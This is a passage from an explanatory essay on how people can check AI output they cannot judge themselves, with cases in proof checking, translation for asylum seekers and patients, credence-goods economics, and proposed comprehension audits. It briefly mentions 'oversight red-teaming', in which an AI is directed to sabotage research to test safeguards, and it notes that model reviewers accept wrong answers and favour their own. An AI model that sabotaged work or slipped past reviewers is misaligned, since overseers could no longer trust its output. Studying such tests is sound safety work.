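A complete list of requirements is also rare outside tasks like scheduling. A visitor who checked the museum's translations by looking up random words would eventually catch "write", because no dictionary gives that as a meaning of "pisar". However many times they repeated the check, they would not catch "I saw history come to life", because "historia" can mean either "history" or "story", so *q* is 100% for that error.

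Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second model acted as the reviewer but chose its own questions instead of following their rules for checks. On GPQA Diamond, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones without revision. The pair did worse on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. An answer can pass even long questioning because the reviewer doesn't know enough to ask the right question.

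### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Running it takes no mathematical skill, and it rejects invalid steps however persuasive they are. In the interactive-proof analysis, *q* is zero and, assuming the software works, *c* is 100%, so one pass is enough.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a formal language. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who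 maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean can't confirm that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to. This is much less work than checking the proof, because the statement is only a few lines long. The zeta function takes a complex number *s* and returns another. The hypothesis is roughly that if the function is zero at *s*, and *s* is not one of the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. A reader must check the wording of this statement, the definition of the zeta function, and that the proof uses no extra assumptions.

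A formal statement can also contain a fluent error. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative. The proof is valid, but a reader who took it to be about ordinary subtraction would believe something false. Catching this takes knowledge of Lean, so non-experts still depend on people who have it.

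Human readers have to check any proof that comes without code a computer can check. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with such code, which left nearly 400 without it.

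A wrong sign in a written proof is easy to overlook because the surrounding sentence reads the same either way. Lean would reject a step that depended on it. The three withdrawals don't give an error rate for the collection, because they reflect only the errors someone found within a day. Even for the manuscripts with code, a person must compare each formal statement with what the paper claims. This is probably harder for an obscure result than for the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians can state from memory.

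Formal proof can also establish that a program meets a specification. But if the shop owner's specification doesn't mention refunds, a program that ignores them can still meet it. There is no formal definition of a faithful translation of a discharge sheet, so formal proof can't help the patient who receives a translated one.

### A language with no bilingual speakers

The experiments with human judges all had reference labels, because somebody knew the right answers. Christiano (2020), in *"Unsupervised" Translation as a Safety Problem*, considers a case where nobody does. Suppose we have plenty of text in English and in an alien language, Klingon, but no translations between them and no one who speaks both. A model trained on all of it becomes fluent in both. It seems to have learned a great deal about what Klingon words mean, but it isn't clear how to train it to give those meanings in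 English.

Human ratings are inadequate because a rater who knows no Klingon can judge only the English in a translation. Debate is difficult too. If one debater says that "qapla" means "great success" and the other says "minor success", no single quotation settles the dispute. The debaters would have to combine weak evidence from many sentences, and to interpret each sentence they would have to agree on what its other words mean. They may not even be able to cite the evidence, just as a fluent Spanish speaker can't list the conversations where they learned a word.

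Sandwiching would at least let researchers practice on languages where experts can check the results. They could develop a method on Spanish without help from Spanish speakers, then have Spanish speakers score the results. If the method worked on many such languages, there would be some reason to trust it on Klingon, but nobody could confirm that it had worked there.

Methods for learning to translate without matched texts already exist. Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, trained a system to represent sentences from two languages in a common form and to reconstruct them from it. Christiano finds such methods impressive but insufficient. They produce a translation but no account of how sure the system is and no description of a concept that English lacks, and they may not use everything the model has learned. Reconstruction,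 like back-translation, can also miss consistent errors. A system that always swapped "great" and "minor" could turn a sentence into Klingon and back without any visible error.

Christiano suggests training a helper model that explains Klingon phrases in English. People who know no Klingon would read a passage with the helper's explanations and try to predict the next Klingon word. Training would reward the helper when their predictions were right, which anyone can check against the text. The same people would then use the helper to judge proposed translations, and their ratings would train the translator.

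This replaces a question nobody can answer with one that can be checked against the text. But a helper could succeed without explaining anything. One reader of the post objected that if the next word is Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could simply say so or invent a story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, and the prediction would be right either way. Christiano acknowledges that the scheme depends on favouring honest explanations over such tricks from the start, says there is no credible way yet to do this, and calls the whole idea a "vague hope".

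One alternative readers proposed is to have two models each write a complete English–Klingon dictionary and have a judge decide which is more useful for understanding a random passage. Someone replied that a person with a dictionary is still a mediocre translator, and that "useful" would need a definition, perhaps how well the dictionary helps someone predict the next word, which leads back to the helper model.

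Another reader suggested giving a language model the beginning of a text in Klingon and rewarding a translator for continuing it with text the model assigns a high probability. This would favour natural Klingon that suits the context, and might rule out some bad translations. But "great success" and "minor success" could both fit, so it would mostly reward fluency.

Translating animal communication is a real case of this problem, because no bilingual speaker can say whether a translation is right. Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues study translation without matched texts in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, a paper motivated by Project CETI, an effort to understand sperm whales. Watching what the whales do next would give researchers some evidence if a call seemed to announce a dive, but much less if it seemed to describe the past.

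## Trust and responsibility when users cannot check

For most AI output in use today, such as a translation from Pashto, somebody has the skill to find the errors. A translation from sperm whale would be an exception, because nobody can check it. Whether a qualified person sees the output depends largely on who would pay them to check it and who is harmed if they don't.

### Services that buyers cannot judge

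In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" for things whose quality a buyer can't readily judge even after using them. Car repair is a standard example. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver still doesn't know whether the old part was faulty. By contrast, a buyer can judge a chair in the shop and a restaurant meal after eating it.

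When buyers can't judge a seller's work, economists expect the market to fail in three ways: the seller may do more than the buyer needs, do less, or charge for work that never happened. Careful sellers also suffer, because buyers won't pay extra for care they can't see.

A customer who can't read one of the languages in a translation can't fully check it, so an agency could skip the human review to save money, or charge for a review that nobody carried out. Damian Harris-Hernandez, whose charity translates for Afghan refugees and uses only human translators, describes this incentive in Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). He sees little advantage in machine translation except for a provider who doesn't know the language and has a customer to serve.

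Other AI output is only partly a credence good. The shop owner will notice if a sales program crashes, but may never notice that it leaves out refunds.

Unlike a dishonest mechanic who knowingly replaces a good part, a company that runs a translation system usually doesn't know which of its translated sentences are wrong. Even an honest company will therefore sell some errors, so making sellers honest would solve only part of the problem.

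### Complaints count only the errors that users discover

Companies normally learn about bad products from complaints, ratings and lost customers, but none of these reflects errors that users never notice. Suppose system A gets 4% of documents wrong and its users discover half of those errors, while system B gets 10% wrong but its errors read better, so users discover only a tenth of them. Users then find errors in 2% of A's documents and 1% of B's, so B can receive fewer complaints even though it is wrong more often.

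| Per 1,000 documents | Errors | Errors users discover |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 20 |
| System B | 100 | 10 |

A company that judged by complaints would replace A with B. Repeat business would also favor B, since people have little reason to abandon a tool that has never visibly failed them. In the museum study, even discovering an error made visitors only slightly less willing to use the translator again.

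Satisfaction surveys have the same weakness. Xiao and colleagues cite surveys in which UK residents were highly satisfied with machine translation for low-stakes uses, and Nunes Vieira (2024), who found that public service professionals frequently use it at work without formal training. These professionals' satisfaction would be weak evidence of accuracy, because errors often harm someone other than the person who chose the tool. A housing officer who misunderstands a tenant may close the case and think the conversation went well.

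### How some errors came to light

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer at an Israeli settlement, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and the police arrested him. The Arabic phrases for "good morning to you all" and "hurt them" differ by one letter (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*). Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the photograph made the mistranslation seem more plausible.

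According to the newspaper Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, though one could have prevented it by doing so. The police discovered the mistake while interrogating the man and released him. Inquirer Technology's *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) noted that the police confirmed they had arrested him by mistake on suspicion of incitement, but would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's other details.

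The error surfaced quickly because the police questioned the one person who knew what the post meant. Asylum applicants often don't get that chance. Rest of World describes a Pashto-speaking woman who told US interviewers that she had gone through an event alone. An automated tool changed "I" to "we" in her written statement, and a judge rejected her claim because the two accounts didn't match. The English was fluent, and the judge had no reason to suspect the translation. Uma Mirkhail, a translator working with the woman, found the error when she reviewed the documents.

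Another applicant had described abuse by "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but is also colloquial for "my father". The translation said "my boss", and the court initially denied her asylum, according to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*. Even a reader with some Spanish might have approved that translation. Catching the error required knowing the colloquial meaning and noticing that the account was about domestic violence.

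A third applicant, a Brazilian man whom reporters call Carlos, couldn't read in any language. He dictated his application into a tablet in a California detention centre, and an app translated it. The form that reached the court had the wrong names for his city and state, and some sentences were reversed. His translator believes these errors led to the rejection of early attempts to secure his release, according to Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, which doesn't give the court's reasons.

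All three accounts come from Respond Crisis Translation, a group that supplies human translators and therefore sees the cases that went wrong. They show how an error can damage a claim but not how often this happens. Its members have also given a figure of 40%, but it isn't a count. In Context, one translator estimated that 40% of his Afghan cases had run into problems because of machine translation. In Rest of World, a member of the Afghan team predicted that at least 40% of asylum decisions would be incorrect if people relied on machines. Nobody outside the US government seems to know how widely its immigration agencies use these tools, although the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2019 that officers were instructed to use Google Translate to vet applicants' social media.

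In asylum cases, the applicant can also be blamed for an error. Shehadeh (2026) finds the same problem with human interpreters in the United Kingdom, where the official record attributes an interpreter's inconsistencies to the applicant. The investigation draws on only two immigration practitioners, one interpreter and a professional standards body, but the general weakness it identifies is that a mistranslation looks like evidence of lying if the record doesn't treat the translation as a possible source of error.

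Researchers have found most of the known errors in hospital discharge instructions. For example, Martos and colleagues' translators noticed the missing line about rescue medication. If a child had got sicker because of that omission, the parent and the doctor might both have blamed the illness.

Wikipedia depends on readers to correct its articles, which works poorly in languages with few readers and editors. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained such translations. These figures don't measure how much of the translated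 text is wrong.

Even an obvious error can survive in a small Wikipedia edition because hardly anyone reads it. One Greenlandic article gave Canada a population of 41. Developers also train language models on Wikipedia, so bad translations can end up in the text later systems learn a language from.

Larger Wikipedia editions have more people to notice problems. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors restricted some contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI. Some translations had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences, and others contained paragraphs based on unrelated material. An editor can find a swapped source by following the reference, but that check would not reveal a mistranslated verb.

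### Which of the usual remedies apply

The main remedies for credence goods are liability, certification, and separating advice from sale.

Liability makes the seller pay for harm, but only if the victim discovers the error and connects it to the harm. Suppose a $50 human review would prevent an average of $200 of harm per document, but victims prove only one case in ten. Without the review, the seller would pay an average of $20 in compensation per document, so it would save money by skipping a review that is well worth its cost. Courts could multiply the damages by ten, but they would need to estimate how many errors go undiscovered.

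Liability works better when someone else has the skill and a reason to check for errors. A lawyer who cites an invented case faces an opponent who can look it up and gains by exposing it. Applicants like Carlos, who fill in their own forms with an app, have nobody with the skill and a reason to help them find errors.

Developers can also limit their responsibility through terms of use. In 2023, OpenAI's policies barred using ChatGPT for "high-risk government decision-making", including asylum and migration work. Developers can reasonably expect a government agency to know what it is using a translation for and to hire a translator when necessary, but such a ban protects applicants only if someone enforces it.

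Certification suits AI systems better than it suits mechanics in one respect. Experts can test a system on 1,000 translations, and the results will be useful to everyone who uses the same version for similar documents. However, a certificate describes average performance, so a patient who knows that a system gets 98% of discharge sheets right still can't tell whether theirs is among the other 2%. The results may also go out of date if the developer updates the system.

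Separating advice from sale removes a conflict of interest, because a doctor who doesn't sell the medicine gains nothing from prescribing too much of it. For AI output, this would mean having someone other than the provider check the work, which also avoids the tendency of some models to favour their own answers. But an independent checker can miss the same errors as the provider, as when four models all gave high marks to translations in the wrong variety of Arabic.

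### The American rule for health care

US health regulations certify the checker instead of the translation system. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in federally funded health programmes, and one of the regulations under it, 45 CFR 92.201, covers patients with limited English. The wording in force on 20 July 2026 appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. If a hospital or other covered organisation uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of these cases:

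- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

Most discharge sheets would meet at least one of these conditions because they give doses and use medical terms. For conversations, the organisation must offer a qualified interpreter, so reviewing a voice app's output afterwards would not be enough.

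The rule also restricts who counts as qualified. According to McDermott's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, the government's civil rights office emphasised that an employee's own claim to be proficient isn't enough. The museum study supports this requirement, because visitors who knew some Spanish noticed bad English but missed the changes of meaning.

The translation requirement has survived recent legal changes. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule containing it that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. On 1 June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on national origin, among others.

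In July 2026, HHS changed its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act so that policies with a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory purpose no longer create liability. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. The translation requirement is in a separate set of regulations, so its wording is unchanged. But the same office enforces both sets, and enforcement that depends on complaints to that office will miss the errors that patients never discover.

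The evidence behind the requirement is dated. When HHS proposed it in 2022, the department wrote that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for actual use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Wu and colleagues' more recent test of ChatGPT-4 found no potentially harmful errors, but it covered only four instruction sheets. That is far too few to justify dropping the review, and results for widely spoken languages may not apply to rarer ones. Still, reviewing every sheet in Spanish probably helps less than it did, and a hospital might do better to have its translators spend more time on other languages.

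The European Union's AI Act is broader but less specific. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capabilities and limits, but it doesn't require a translator to check a translation. The Act's preamble gives "translation of initial documents" as an example of preparatory work that poses little risk to the decision that follows, although the woman whose "I" became "we" lost her case because of an error in such a document.

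The United Kingdom does not require accreditation even for human interpreters in asylum cases. According to Shehadeh, the government selects them through a procurement process driven by cost. The theory of credence goods predicts that buyers who can't judge quality but can easily compare prices will tend to choose the cheapest provider.

### A reviewer without the skill or the time

The American rule specifies who must review a translation, but not how long the review should take or how many errors it should find. A qualified translator with a minute for each passage can miss most of the major errors, as the human graders in the 2024 and 2025 translation competitions seem to have done. A hospital could therefore comply with the rule and still give a patient a translation with a major error.

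Software development already shows signs of this problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183%. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate for these changes, and to 36% for changes that did show signs of AI use.

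Counting only completed reviews of the changes without detected AI use would have shown no decline. Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understood less, since the code may have been cleaner or more repetitive. The researchers call the result only suggestive, but it shows why a signature is weak evidence that a person has checked something.

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", which would test whether the people responsible for AI-produced research understand it. The process would work as follows:

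1. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a company trains its models.
2. After studying it, the auditor calls in the people responsible at short notice, so that they have little time to cram.
3. They explain the work in a meeting and answer questions without help from AI. Different people can answer different questions, but someone must understand each important aspect.
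4. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must hold back any system that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem.

If failures were repeated, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. The contributors need to understand the design, code and process thoroughly, but they don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if nobody in the industry could.

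Auditors would check only a sample. If a share *r* of the work would fail, and they pick *n* pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If 25% of cases are failures, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. If 5% are, it takes 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they miss half of them because people fluently explain work they understand badly, 17 audits at the 25% rate give only a 90% chance, and it takes 35 to get back to 99%.

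The audits would expose reviewers who lack the skill or time to follow what they approve, which a signature doesn't reveal. They might also change how people work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked automated advice more carefully. But reviewers can understand a piece of work and still miss its errors. Most of the NASA scientists, for example, didn't check the citations in AI answers about their own papers.

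A more direct test would be to plant errors and count how many get through. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a related proposal, "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether its safeguards catch the sabotage. A hospital could similarly slip a few altered translations into a reviewer's queue and remove them before they reached patients. This would measure the reviewer's false approval rate, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

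An audit is also a credence good, since the public can't easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access have a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues regard mandatory external audits, with an auditor the company didn't choose, as a strong safeguard. This applies to audits the principle that advice should be separate from sale. But few organisations have the expertise, and no company has yet tried the method.

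Any required reviewer can also become a scapegoat. Bodkin and colleagues cite Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for a system they can't understand or control. They propose holding the team and its managers responsible and prohibiting retaliation against individuals. A hospital translator with hundreds of sheets to approve by the end of the day would need similar protection, or the review would do more to shift blame than to prevent harm.

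### The cost of going without

Human review costs money and takes time, and many people who use machine translation have no human alternative. According to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, US immigration judges have ordered asylum seekers back to the countries they fled because the applicants couldn't complete the application in English, even when no language services were available. Courts that couldn't find adequate interpreters have also kept people in detention longer. Having no translation hurt these applicants, though a bad one might have hurt them too. In *Lost in AI mistranslation*, Respond Crisis Translation, which has criticized the tools, attributes asylum seekers' dependence on them to a lack of funding.

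Suppose a hospital has 100 patients who don't read English, and its translators have time to review 40 discharge sheets. In this invented example, 30% of patients misunderstand something important when given an English sheet, 8% when given an unreviewed machine translation, and 2% when given a reviewed one.

| Policy | Patients who misunderstand |
|---|---|
| Reviewed translations for 40, English for 60 | 0.8 + 18 = 18.8 |
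| Unreviewed translations for all 100 | 8 |
| Reviewed translations for 40, unreviewed for 60 | 0.8 + 4.8 = 5.6 |
| Reviewed translations for all 100 | 2 |

Withholding every unreviewed translation gives the worst result here. It would beat giving everyone an unreviewed translation only if more than 18.8% of those translations misled the patient. All misunderstandings count equally in this comparison, but a fluent error can be worse than no information. A patient who can't read the sheet knows they need help and may call the hospital, while one who reads a mistranslated instruction to keep taking a medicine has no reason to call.

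The American rule doesn't permit the first policy, because it also requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to give every such patient meaningful access, with language help that is free, accurate and timely. The rule is meant to lead to the last row, which requires the hospital to hire more translators or buy their services. A clinic that can't find a translator for a rare language may end up with the first row anyway. In an emergency, the rule lets staff rely on an unqualified adult, or even a child, until a qualified interpreter arrives. It has no similar exception for machine translation of critical text, although a current system might well translate better than a child.

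What people can use instead of AI also depends on the task. People with medical questions can use search engines and health websites. In Bean and colleagues' study, the control group used these and did at least as well as the participants who used chatbots. Barring chatbots from answering medical questions would therefore harm those people less than barring them from translating would harm a Pashto speaker with a form to complete.

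Unreviewed output is especially risky in asylum cases because a mistranslation can become the applicant's own sworn account. But a court that can't afford to have every page reviewed could keep the original beside the translation and mark the machine-translated passages. If two accounts conflicted, the judge could have a translator check the disputed sentence before ruling. In the Pashto case, the translator would have needed to check a few pronouns.
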